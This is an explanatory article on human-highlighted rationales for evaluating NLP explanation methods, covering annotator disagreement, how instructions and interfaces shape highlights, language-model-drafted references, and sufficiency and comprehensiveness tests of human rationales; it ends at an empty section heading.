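Redundant evidence is harder to detect. If a review says "a masterpiece" in its first paragraph and "I loved every minute" in its last, either phrase alone justifies a positive label. If two careful people each mark a different one, their highlights will share no words, yet each might accept the other's choice. Researchers can test this by showing one person's highlights to another, who doesn't have to pick the same words to find them sufficient. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, did something similar with ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One legal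 expert highlighted the facts that supported a violation. Another saw only the highlights and judged whether they supported that outcome and were sufficient to reach it. Namazov and colleagues report that the human highlights were far more sufficient than those of two automatic methods.

Finally, people may read the text differently. A reader who takes "superb" as sarcasm won't mark it as praise, and lawyers can disagree about which facts matter under a legal test. In subjective tasks, annotators' backgrounds can also affect how they read. Adding annotators won't remove these differences, because each reading may be defensible.

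People who highlight the same words can still disagree about what they mean. The experts told Xu and colleagues that they might have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently, which could lead to opposite predictions. Highlights show which facts an expert considered relevant, but not how the expert reasoned from those facts to a conclusion.

### What disagreement does to a benchmark

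No explanation can match both A and B, so the highest possible average F1 against the two is 0.79, which a method reaches by copying either person exactly. A researcher who expects a good explanation to score close to 1 will underrate it. A method can also score higher than 0.57, the F1 between A and B, without copying either person. One that marks "actress", "absolutely" and "superb" averages 0.78, because its highlights overlap more with each person's than the two people's overlap with each other. A method that beats the human score therefore hasn't necessarily found better evidence than people did.

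Disagreement can also change which method scores higher. Suppose one method highlights "absolutely superb" and another highlights "actress is absolutely superb". The first scores higher against A's highlight (1 versus 0.67), but the second scores higher against B's (0.89 versus 0.57). Merging the human highlights into one gold rationale doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on how they are merged. Keeping only the words that both people marked gives A's highlight, while keeping every word that either person marked gives B's.

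Random slips by an annotator lower every method's score, but over thousands of texts they are unlikely to favour one method much. A consistent habit can bias the comparison however many texts the benchmark contains. For example, if the annotator always stops highlighting early, the benchmark will favour methods that return short highlights.

Xu and colleagues compared six models' attributions with each of two experts' highlights on human rights cases, and the models' scores were too close to rank them meaningfully. Kappa was between 0.114 and 0.118 for the expert who marked more, and between 0.092 and 0.098 for the other. The standard errors were around 0.035, many times larger than the gaps between models. All six models agreed more with the expert who marked more, which the team thought might be a side effect of the highlights' length.

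### Reporting a human score beside a model's

Human and model scores can be compared only if researchers calculate them in the same way, on the same texts and in the same units. The table below shows scores calculated this way for A, B and the model from the scoring examples, which marked only "superb".

| Comparison | Token F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Model with A and B (average) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
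| One random word with A and B (average) | 0.15 | 0 |

The model falls short of human agreement by token F1 but matches it by kappa. A paper that gave the model's F1 next to the annotators' kappa would make the model look better than people, although the two numbers measure different things. Mihaila's results could mislead readers in a similar way because they pair human alpha with the new method's F1. Of the three datasets, SST-2 has the highest human alpha (0.84) but the method's lowest F1 (0.398). Readers would need the F1 between the two annotators to know how far the method falls short of human agreement.

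With more than two annotators, researchers can score each pair of annotators against each other and average the results, then score the model against each annotator and average those. If the gold rationale is a majority vote, they should remove an annotator's own marks from the vote before scoring that annotator against it. They should score the model against the same reduced votes, since otherwise the model and the annotators are scored against different references.

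In Xu and colleagues' study, the two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.12 between a model and an expert is half that figure, and the models ranged from about 40% to 50% of it. That is still a large gap, but much of the models' distance from 1 reflects disagreement between the experts.

An average can hide which annotators a model resembles, so it helps to report a score for each annotator too. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) compares each model separately with each of the five experts who annotated the Indian judgments. Malik and colleagues also report separate scores, which show why the measure used needs to be stated. Measured by shared single words (ROUGE-1), their model's explanations were closest to Expert 2's (0.517) and furthest from Expert 4's (0.391). When the team divided the overlap by the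 length of the shorter explanation, Expert 4 scored higher than Expert 2 (0.834 and 0.589).

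## How do instructions, interfaces and the unit of annotation change the highlights?

Annotator A highlighted two words of the example sentence and annotator B highlighted five, though both called the review positive for the same reason. Personal habit explains some differences like this. Researchers also affect the highlights when they word the instructions, design the interface and decide whether people mark words, phrases or whole sentences.

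### Rewording the request

Researchers have asked for highlights in film reviews in different ways. Zaidan and colleagues asked for "the most important words and phrases", while a 2020 paper by Sen and colleagues asked for "ALL" the words and phrases that suggest the label. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) tested whether such choices matter. They recruited 332 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and gave everyone the same ten film reviews, 2,254 words in all. Two reviews were very positive, two were very negative, two were long, two were short, and two mostly summarized the film. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative. On the next screen, they selected the words that supported their label by clicking single words or dragging across several.

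The first 119 participants each received one of six instructions. Two were close to the wordings above. A third, the plain baseline, asked for the most important words and phrases that suggest the label, and a fourth added that people should select only words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews. The last two told people to aim for 10% to 20% of the words, and one of these came with an on-screen counter.

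The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instruction. The differences were not statistically significant, but they could still be real, because Sullivan and colleagues analysed only 18 people per instruction and people varied a lot. With Zaidan and colleagues' wording, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. The percentage target was also a weak test, since people marked roughly that percentage without being given a target.

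The instructions had little effect on which words people chose. The team counted how many of the 18 people marked each word, and these counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.95 between instructions, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.65 when the team compared random groups of three people instead of 18. Many datasets have only three annotators per text, so hiring three different people could change the highlights more than rewording the request. Agreement between individuals was low for every wording (mean alpha 0.28 to 0.35). It tended to be highest on the short reviews and lowest on the long and ambiguous ones.

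### Clicking instead of dragging

In another part of the experiment, 88 new participants either highlighted text using versions of Zaidan and colleagues' instructions or gave labels only. Participants who could drag across a phrase marked a median of 14.2% of words. The median was 5.7% for those who had to click each word separately, although they could have marked the same phrases with a few more clicks. It was 4.5% for a third group, who also had to click and were asked to mark "words" instead of "words and phrases".

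One review begins, "This has to be the worst movie I have seen." All 18 people in each group marked "worst". Nine of those who could drag marked all of "worst movie I have seen", compared with three of those who had to click and one of those who had to click and were asked for words. The review ends with a long joke about watching the film only if every other movie on earth "had been destroyed". Most people who couldn't drag marked just "destroyed", which means little by itself. Adjectives made up 17.1% of the marked words in the dragging group and 37.4% in the group asked for words. An attribution method that picks out single adjectives would therefore tend to look better when compared with clicked highlights than with dragged ones.

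Sullivan and colleagues suggest removing the option to drag if researchers want consistent highlights and can accept less meaningful ones. Their figures only partly support this advice. People who had to click on "words and phrases" had a mean alpha of 0.29, no better than people who could drag in the earlier experiments. Alpha rose to 0.38 only when people had to click and the instruction asked for words instead of "words and phrases".

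Highlighting also takes time. Participants who labelled and highlighted took about 2.5 times as long as those who only labelled, and Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took about twice as long. The extra time may depend on how detailed the rationale has to be. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues found that experienced workers judging the relevance of web pages took almost no extra time to give rationales. According to a catalogue of rationale datasets from Utrecht University, those workers copied two or three sentences from the page, which is less work than going through a long review word by word.

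### Adding examples or a definition

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, changed more than the wording of the instructions. They chose 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 100 commonsense questions from CoS-E, all with obvious correct labels, and told annotators the labels. For each text, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, entered a 1 or a 0 for every word to show whether it was important.

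Finding workers who did the job properly was difficult. Amazon records how much of a worker's past work clients have approved. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions marked no words, although the instructions warned that this would lead to rejection. The figure was about 1.7% for workers above 95%. But at every approval level, some workers marked only the first word, or mostly punctuation and words such as "is" and "the". Some workers with Amazon's "master" qualification did the same. Chiang and Lee therefore ran ten trial tasks and picked workers by hand, based on how long they took and whether their answers were valid.

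These workers received seven different instructions. Four were vague and asked for "words" or "parts" that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more asked for parts that support the label and included four worked examples, which marked either as few words as possible or complete phrases. The last defined the words to mark as those whose removal would decrease the worker's confidence in the label.

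The table shows the results for SST-2. Stop words are common words such as "the". The last three columns show how well three attribution methods matched the highlights, measured by kappa.

| Instruction | Words marked | Stop words among them | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
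| Parts that support | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 27% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Examples with few words | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Examples with complete phrases | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The vague wordings changed the length of the highlights somewhat, but with no clear pattern. Replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" shortened the highlights when people were asked for words and lengthened them when people were asked for parts. The examples with complete phrases raised the share of words marked from 32% to 45%. The examples with few words didn't have the intended effect. People marked 36% of words, slightly more than with the same request and no examples. The removal definition gave the shortest highlights on both datasets, with 21% of words on SST-2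 and 20% on CoS-E.

On SST-2, people who followed the removal definition also agreed with one another much more than people who followed any of the other six instructions, including the two with examples. This difference mostly disappeared on CoS-E, where agreement was fairly high whatever the instruction. Chiang and Lee suggest that short questions leave people less to choose from, and that common sense varies less between people than taste in films.

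The removal definition makes the task clearer, but it also changes what counts as evidence. If either "a masterpiece" or "I loved every minute" would justify the label alone, an annotator who applied the definition strictly would mark neither, because removing one leaves the other to support the label. An annotator asked for supporting words would probably mark both.

### Whether the instruction changes which method wins

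Chiang and Lee trained the language model BERT on each dataset and applied five attribution methods to it. For each text, they kept as many of a method's top words as the three annotators had marked on average. They calculated kappa between these words and each annotator's, and used the highest of the three values.

The choice of instruction could change which explanation method scored best on SST-2. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 0.47 against highlights collected with the removal definition, ahead of the plain gradient method's 0.42. Against highlights from people who had seen examples with complete phrases, it scored 0.34, behind the plain gradient method's 0.41. The classifier and the importance scores were the same in both comparisons, so only the human highlights and the number of top words, which the highlights determined,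 had changed.

The score for Integrated Gradients falls almost steadily as people mark more words. The scores for Occlusion and LIME fall similarly, while the score for the plain gradient method hardly changes. Perhaps the first three methods rank a few words well but have to include worse ones when the human highlights are longer. Researchers who encourage long highlights would then unintentionally favour the plain gradient method.

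Occlusion scored no higher against the highlights for the removal definition than against those for "parts that support", even though it hides words from the model much as the annotators imagined removing them. Both scores were 0.34, the highest that occlusion got.

These results come from 100 sentences and have no error margins. Using the best of three kappas also favours instructions that lead to more varied highlights. The pattern didn't repeat on CoS-E, where the plain gradient method (0.55 to 0.61) beat Integrated Gradients (0.29 to 0.36) under every instruction. The CoS-E model chose the right answer only 48.5% of the time, which may have made its decisions harder to explain. The SST-2 results show that instructions can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens.

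### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Sullivan and colleagues concluded that instructions have only a small effect on highlights, whereas Chiang and Lee concluded that different instructions lead to quite different highlights. Their data conflict less than their conclusions. In both experiments, rewording a vague request had no large, consistent effect. The bigger changes came from giving examples with complete phrases, using the removal definition and no longer letting annotators drag, all of which affect what annotators do. Sullivan and colleagues didn't compare instructions with and without worked examples, or test a definition as concrete as the removal definition.

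The two teams also measured similarity differently. Chiang and Lee compared individuals who had received different instructions and mostly found poor agreement. But individuals given the same vague instruction didn't agree well either, so much of the disagreement probably came from the people rather than the instructions. Sullivan and colleagues compared the combined choices of 18 people, which evens out individual habits.

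Asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" shortened the highlights a little in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, but asking for "words" instead of "parts" had no consistent effect in Chiang and Lee's. The interface may explain the difference, because Chiang and Lee's workers had to enter a number for each word whichever instruction they received.

Chiang and Lee's workers also saw the correct label first, while Sullivan and colleagues' participants chose their own. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes that most rationale datasets give annotators the label. Annotators who disagree with it must justify an answer they would not have chosen. The paper's own annotators chose their labels and could call a text neutral, but the team discarded the neutral cases because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for a neutral label.

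Anyone using an existing dataset needs to know these details, but they are often missing. Chiang and Lee looked up how researchers had collected the rationales in ERASER's seven datasets. They found the annotators' qualifications and pay but no detailed instructions for three datasets, and instructions but no qualifications or pay for the other four.

### All the evidence, or enough of it

Some projects ask annotators to mark all of the evidence, and others ask only for enough to justify the label. Scoring against a merely sufficient rationale penalizes explanations that find further evidence, while scoring against an exhaustive one penalizes methods meant to return only a phrase or two. The Utrecht University catalogue lists instructions of both kinds. One project asked for rationales that are "short and coherent, yet sufficient", and another wanted the most important words and phrases,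 "but not all". Sen and colleagues capitalized "ALL" in their instructions. A project on political comments gave annotators a range for the number of words to choose and defined a word as important if masking it would make classification more difficult. This definition is close to Chiang and Lee's, which is based on removal.

Writing "ALL" in the instruction may not be enough to get exhaustive rationales. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, people given Sen and colleagues' wording didn't mark significantly more than people asked for the most important words. DeYoung and colleagues did more to obtain exhaustive rationales for ERASER, which they call "comprehensive", a word they also use for a test of the model. For the film reviews, they hired two fluent English speakers at $8.50 an hour to mark the 200 test reviews. Each annotator first marked six reviews, which the team compared with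 its own highlights. Four medical professionals marked 125 reports of medical trials after a pilot with three documents, taking an average of 31 minutes per report. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the team collected three annotations for each of 199 documents. The task took longer than the team had expected, 21 minutes on average, so the crowd workers, who were paid $1.50 per document, earned about $4.30 an hour.

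The new annotators marked much more text. The table compares the original and exhaustive rationales in the validation data, using averages calculated from DeYoung and colleagues' totals.

| | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, exhaustive | Medical trials, original | Medical trials, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text marked | 7.45% | 19.10% | 1.38% | 4.47% |
| Passages per review or question | 7.6 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
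| Tokens per passage | 6.6 | 12.8 | 40.3 | 35.2 |

In the medical reports, almost all of the increase came from additional passages, which is what an exhaustive rationale should add. The experts found about five pieces of evidence per question where the original annotators had marked one or two, and their passages were slightly shorter. In the film reviews, the number of passages rose by about half while their average length nearly doubled. Some of the extra text is evidence that the original annotator had left unmarked, but much of it may be extra context around each phrase, like the words that B marked and A didn't. The annotators changed as well as the instruction, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the request for all the evidence. The size of the increase also depends on the documents, since Brinner and Zarrieß found a much larger share marked in the exhaustive film rationales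 they used.

DeYoung and colleagues describe the rationales in their other four datasets, including CoS-E, as "more or less" exhaustive by default. Chiang and Lee's workers marked between 20% and 43% of the words in CoS-E questions, depending on the instruction, so even for a short question it isn't obvious which words an exhaustive rationale should include.

Most exhaustive rationales also leave out evidence against the label. A reader who calls the example review positive cannot mark "the plot drags". In a part of Sullivan and colleagues' experiment with 125 people, some participants highlighted the evidence for their own label and then the evidence for the opposite one. The median participant marked 10.3% to 12.9% of the words for the chosen label and another 3.5% to 4.8% for the opposite one, depending on the instruction. Agreement on the opposing evidence was even lower, with a mean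 alpha between 0.19 and 0.26. Marking both sides would let researchers credit a method that ranks "drags" highly, but collecting both sets of highlights took about 3.8 times as long as collecting labels alone.

### Words, phrases and sentences

The size of the marked unit varies widely within ERASER. In the training data, the average piece of evidence is 1.8 tokens long in e-SNLI, where annotators marked words in pairs of short sentences, 7.7 in the film reviews, 31.3 in FEVER and 110.2 in BoolQ. In BoolQ, the evidence is a whole Wikipedia passage rather than a highlight in the usual sense, even if a single sentence in it answers the question. The questions came from these passages, which DeYoung and colleagues searched for in a later copy of the encyclopedia.

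Larger units include words that aren't evidence for the label. When annotators have to mark the whole example sentence, for instance, they include "the plot drags". Smaller units can lose the meaning of a phrase. One review in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment called the story "not very interesting", and some participants marked the full phrase as negative evidence and "interesting" alone as positive evidence. A list of single words can't show that the word counts for one label and the phrase for the other. In two of the groups that highlighted evidence for both labels, more than 70% of participants marked the same word for both at least once.

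The unit of annotation can also favour one type of explanation. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose LIME-LLM, a version of LIME in which a language model rewrites parts of a text instead of deleting them. On SST-2, Integrated Gradients had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than LIME-LLM (0.483 against 0.425). They argue that gradient methods tend to mark single words, which match sparse human highlights, while LIME-LLM spreads importance over phrases. This would explain the result, but they didn't collect phrase-level highlights to test it.

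Some datasets have stricter rules about which words annotators mark. In e-SNLI, annotators judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They had to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, but could mark words only in the second for "neither". An explanation of a "neither" prediction that marks a word in the first sentence will therefore always lose precision, regardless of what the model used or the annotators thought. Researchers who record where people look or click in an image avoid such rules, but they don't ask people for reasons.

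### References drafted by a language model

A newer way to save time is to have a language model propose the highlights and people check them. The alpha of 0.84 for SST-2, one of the highest published figures for highlights, seems to come from this procedure. Mihaila writes in the main text of his paper that two people "independently annotated" the test sentences, but in the appendix he writes that two people checked a language model's highlights on 195 sentences from SST-2 and 51 from CoLA. *LIME-LLM* reports the same alpha and contains the same two accounts.

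Mihaila compared several language models on HateXplain, which already had human highlights, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote 30 examples by hand for each new dataset and tried seven versions of the prompt. On SST-2, the best version had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77 against human highlights, so people had not marked about four in ten of the words it marked. An alpha of 0.84 between the checkers could mean that both corrected these words in the same way or that both left them marked.

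Agreement between checkers can be high even if the draft is worthless. Suppose a draft marks 20% of the words at random, and two careless checkers each reverse 3% of its decisions, also at random. Their alpha would be about 0.83 because they started from the same draft. Two people who each highlighted an unmarked text at random would have an alpha near 0.

When two careful people approve the same drafted highlight, we learn that both find it acceptable, but not how much their highlights would have differed without the draft. The alphas for HateXplain and the human rights cases measure that difference, so the 0.84 isn't evidence that people agree more about sentiment than about hate speech.

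Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a draft influences people who are highlighting evidence, but there is evidence about labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowd workers' answers moved towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. The paper leaves open whether experts would resist better. Using a draft that several language models agree on wouldn't necessarily help. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that the models it tested agreed more with each other than with human labels, which suggests that they share some errors.

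Reference highlights drafted by a language model can also make a benchmark circular. Mihaila's explanation method, ExpNet, learns from highlights in two datasets and is then tested on a third. When it is tested on SST-2, the highlights in one of the two training datasets come from the same language model that drafted the test highlights, so ExpNet could gain by learning that model's highlighting patterns. The 13 established methods it was compared with couldn't gain in this way. However, ExpNet also did best on HateXplain, where people marked the reference highlights themselves. Its F1 there was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the next best method, so circularity can't explain all of its advantage.

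*LIME-LLM* raises a similar concern, because its main results use a newer Claude model to rewrite the texts. Mihaila and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On SST-2, Gemini scored 0.682, Claude 0.681 and GPT-4.1 0.578, where chance is 0.5. On CoLA, Claude scored 0.598, GPT-4.1 0.578 and Gemini 0.544. With only 50 sentences per dataset, these scores don't show a clear advantage for the drafting model's own family.

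A simple precaution is to let annotators answer before they see the draft. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, showed annotators the language model's output only after they had made a first judgment. The output included some labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Researchers could collect highlights in the same order, at least for a sample of texts, and report the agreement between annotators before and after they saw the draft.

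## Do trained models find human rationales sufficient and comprehensive?

Comparing annotators shows whether people agree on the evidence, but not whether a classifier needs that evidence for its prediction. Researchers can test this with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which they normally use to check the faithfulness of model rationales. Carton and colleagues applied both measures to human rationales in 2020 and knew of no earlier systematic attempt. An explanation that exactly copies a human highlight gets a perfect plausibility score, but it fails the sufficiency test if the classifier can't reach its prediction from the highlight alone.

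### Keeping the highlight and removing it

Take the earlier example of a review that calls a film "a masterpiece" in its first paragraph and ends with "I loved every minute". An annotator highlights only "a masterpiece". A classifier reads four versions of the review and gives these probabilities that it is positive:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.95 |
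| Highlight only | 0.70 |
| Review without the highlight | 0.60 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is high if the prediction survives on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction weakens when the rationale is gone. Carton and colleagues use these formulas:

- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale only))
- comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

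Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted from the full text, even if that prediction was wrong. The highlight in the example has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a comprehensiveness of 0.35. The "max" turns negative differences into 0, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. Without it, sufficiency would exceed 1 if the rationale made the model more confident than the full text did. Carton and colleagues found that the "max" made little practical difference.

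ERASER scores sufficiency in the opposite direction. DeYoung and colleagues define it as the drop in probability itself, so the same highlight scores 0.25 and lower is better. On ERASER's film reviews, LIME's rationales had a sufficiency of 0.093 and random ones 0.330, so LIME's did better. Higher comprehensiveness is better in both papers, although ERASER's version can be negative.

### Comparing with an empty text

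A classifier gives a probability for each class even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore measure how far the probability falls when all the text is removed, and call this the null difference. In the example, it is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. An empty rationale would already have a sufficiency of 0.55, while one covering the whole review would have a comprehensiveness of only 0.45. Compared with these values, the highlight's sufficiency of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, and its comprehensiveness of 0.35 is more impressive.

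Normalisation puts the two scores on the same scale:

- normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of an empty rationale) = (0.75 − 0.55) ÷ 0.45 = 0.44
- normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ comprehensiveness of the whole text = 0.35 ÷ 0.45 = 0.78

The full review raises the probability by 0.45. The highlight alone raises it by 0.20, and deleting the highlight from the review lowers it by 0.35. The highlight appears more sufficient than comprehensive on the raw scores, but more comprehensive than sufficient on the normalised scores.

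Normalisation works badly when the null difference is small, because it turns a small change in probability into a large score. Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each word, often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 on one of the study's datasets. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.52 without the rationale and is 0.50 for an empty text, the null difference is 0.10, and normalisation raises the comprehensiveness from 0.08 to 0.80. Carton and colleagues traced some surprisingly high scores for logistic regression to this effect.

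### Six datasets and four types of model

The study used four datasets from ERASER: the film reviews with their original highlights, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI. It also used WikiAttack, a collection of Wikipedia comments, and SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. Annotators had marked every personal attack in 1,049 of the WikiAttack comments. In SST, annotators had rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence but hadn't highlighted any rationales, so the team wrote an algorithm that kept a phrase if its rating was stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it.

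Carton and colleagues trained four types of model on the full texts: logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), an LSTM (a neural network that reads words in order) and RoBERTa (a language model with about 117 million parameters). They then deleted words from the test texts and computed both scores.

For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, comprehensiveness scores for human rationales averaged between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the dataset. Deleting the text people had marked therefore usually lowered the probability of the model's original prediction considerably, but not to zero. Logistic regression and random forests had much lower scores.

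Sufficiency showed nearly the reverse. On five of the six datasets, it was lower for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. This is more likely to be because the weaker models are less confident to begin with, so their confidence has less room to fall, than because human evidence suits them better. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.60 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one, even an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.90. Normalisation removed the weaker models' apparent advantage, and Carton and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across models without care.

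Comprehensiveness also had no clear link to how exhaustive the rationales were meant to be. For RoBERTa, it was highest on e-SNLI and second highest on the film reviews, whose original annotators were told they didn't have to mark everything. Annotators can leave out a lot of evidence without lowering the score much if the model relies mainly on the phrases they did mark.

### When there is nothing to highlight

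WikiAttack shows why the scores need a baseline. If a comment contains no personal attack, annotators have nothing to mark, so its rationale is empty. RoBERTa predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so removing every word of a harmless comment hardly changed its prediction. For a comment that only said "makes sense" and wished the reader well, the empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0.

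Before normalisation, sufficiency was higher for harmless comments than for attacks, although annotators had marked under 5% of the words in harmless comments and about 35% in attacks. After normalisation, the score for harmless comments fell sharply. The normalised score describes those rationales better, because they gave the model little more information than an empty text would. The annotators hadn't made a mistake, though. These comments are labelled harmless because they contain no insult, and highlighting words can't show that.

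Normalisation also explained a gap in FEVER, where deleting the evidence changed the model's predictions more for claims that the source text refuted than for claims it supported. The gap nearly disappeared after adjusting for what the model predicted from an empty input. In the film reviews and MultiRC, rationales for negative reviews and false answers were still more comprehensive than those for positive reviews and true answers after this adjustment, so a bias towards one class can't explain the difference.

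RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept changing with further training and weren't always highest when the model was most accurate. Most of the changes were modest, but two teams that stopped training at different points could still get different scores for the same highlights from equally accurate models.

### Training on the highlights alone

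Carton and colleagues measured RoBERTa's accuracy because a fall in probability doesn't show whether the model gets more answers wrong. They compared three setups: training and testing on full texts, training on full texts but testing on rationales alone, and training and testing on rationales alone. They expected the first to do best, but at least one of the other two beat it on four of the six datasets.

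Human rationales with similar sufficiency scores could have opposite effects on accuracy. On MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, and RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the rationales alone than from the full passages. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but using only the rationales lowered accuracy.

A rationale can improve accuracy while appearing insufficient because sufficiency compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the right answer. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give an example from MultiRC. Susan calls her five friends, and the model must judge whether "5" correctly answers how many people she called. A model that chose its own evidence from the passage answered "false", but it answered "true" when given only the human rationale. Suppose the probability of "false" fell from 0.80 to 0.10. Sufficiency would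 then be 0.30, even though the human rationale had corrected a mistake.

The same follow-up trained BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, on full MultiRC passages. Its accuracy was 68% on full passages and 74% on human rationales. Removing about 40% of the rationale's words eliminated this advantage, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the model needed more than 90% of the rationale to gain any accuracy over the full text. Annotators who miss evidence may therefore distort these tests more than those who mark too much.

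On e-SNLI, RoBERTa trained on full texts was considerably less accurate when tested on rationales than on full texts. Training it on rationales as well raised its accuracy on them above the level for full texts. This appears to show that the highlights contain everything the model needs once it is used to reading fragments.

The e-SNLI highlights can reveal the label. For pairs labeled neutral, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence, so a lack of highlights in the first sentence suggests that label, whatever the marked words mean. A model trained on the highlights can learn this pattern, a problem known as label leakage. *What to Learn, and How* identifies label leakage as the probable reason BERT reached nearly 100% accuracy on e-SNLI after training on both full texts and human rationales.

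The paper suggests that models trained only on full texts make human rationales look worse than they are, while models trained on rationales can make them look better than they are, so their true value would lie somewhere in between. On that view, MultiRC's rationales are clearly useful to a model and FEVER's are slightly useful, but it is unclear whether e-SNLI's are.

Training on rationales also produces a different model. The new model's accuracy shows how much a model could learn to get from the highlights, which Carton and colleagues call "potential" fidelity. Explaining a particular classifier requires knowing whether that classifier can already use the highlights.

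### What fidelity curves add

Highlighting the entire text gives perfect sufficiency and the highest possible normalised comprehensiveness, but it doesn't identify any evidence. To detect unnecessary words in human rationales, Carton and colleagues removed a random 5% of the words in each rationale, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. They averaged the normalised scores over several random trials and plotted them as "fidelity curves".

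A word removed from the rationale goes back into the rest of the text, so each removal affects both scores. Suppose an annotator highlighted both "a masterpiece" and "I loved every minute" as the rationale for a positive review. If "a masterpiece" is removed from the rationale, the other phrase still supports the label, so sufficiency hardly changes. But the rest of the review now contains "a masterpiece", which may be enough for the classifier to predict "positive" without the rationale, so comprehensiveness falls quickly.

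The result is different if a question can be answered only by combining two sentences. Dropping either one from the rationale makes it insufficient. The dropped sentence doesn't answer the question by itself, so returning it to the rest of the text makes little difference and comprehensiveness falls slowly. The paper distinguishes four patterns:

| Pattern | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | What the rationale contains |
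|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Quickly | Quickly | Few spare words, each useful alone |
| Redundancy | Slowly | Quickly | Several pieces of evidence that could each do the job |
| Irrelevance | Slowly | Slowly | Many words that don't affect the prediction |
| Dependency | Quickly | Slowly | Words or sentences that work only together |

Rationales for the film reviews, SST and WikiAttack fitted the redundancy pattern, while those for MultiRC and e-SNLI fitted the dependency pattern. This makes sense for MultiRC because answering its questions requires information from several sentences.

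On FEVER, both scores fell quickly. The paper's text describes this as a sign of irrelevance, but its table lists the pattern as a sign of brevity. Brevity seems the better explanation, since irrelevant words could be removed without any effect.

Redundancy appeared in all three tasks where the model classifies a single text, and dependency appeared in two of the three where it relates one text to another. Carton and colleagues caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effects of the annotation instructions and other dataset features.

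### Four reasons for a bad score

A human rationale may score poorly because the annotator left out evidence. One FEVER claim gives the year in which Puff Daddy released his album *No Way Out*. The human rationale omitted the album's title, so a model reading only the rationale couldn't tell which release the text was about, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the annotator marked only the first. That insult was enough for the prediction, giving a sufficiency of 1.0, but the unmarked insult was also enough, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In both cases, a more complete rationale would have improved the low score.

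The model may also have learned something other than what the annotator had in mind. One e-SNLI example pairs a man sitting on a couch with the statement that he is lying down on it, and the annotator marked the two verbs. Most people would accept these words as the reason the sentences contradict each other. But when RoBERTa saw only the two verbs, its confidence in its prediction almost vanished, giving a sufficiency of 0.002. Carton and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned the rule people would expect it to use. Good human evidence would also score badly with a model that relies on a shortcut. In these cases, a low score reflects what the model learned and is no reason to correct the highlight.

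A model's bias towards one class can distort the scores in either direction, as it did for harmless comments in WikiAttack. The e-SNLI model had a strong bias towards "neither", although the three labels were about equally common in its data. When such a model predicts the class it favours, even an empty or useless rationale looks sufficient. Comparing the scores with those for an empty text reveals this problem.

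Finally, a text with most of its words deleted may be unlike anything in the training data. A model trained only on full sentences then has to classify "sits" and "laying" on their own. This could explain the low sufficiency of the two verbs just as well as the suggestion that RoBERTa hadn't learned the expected rule, and we can't determine which explanation is right from the score alone.

### The objection to altered texts

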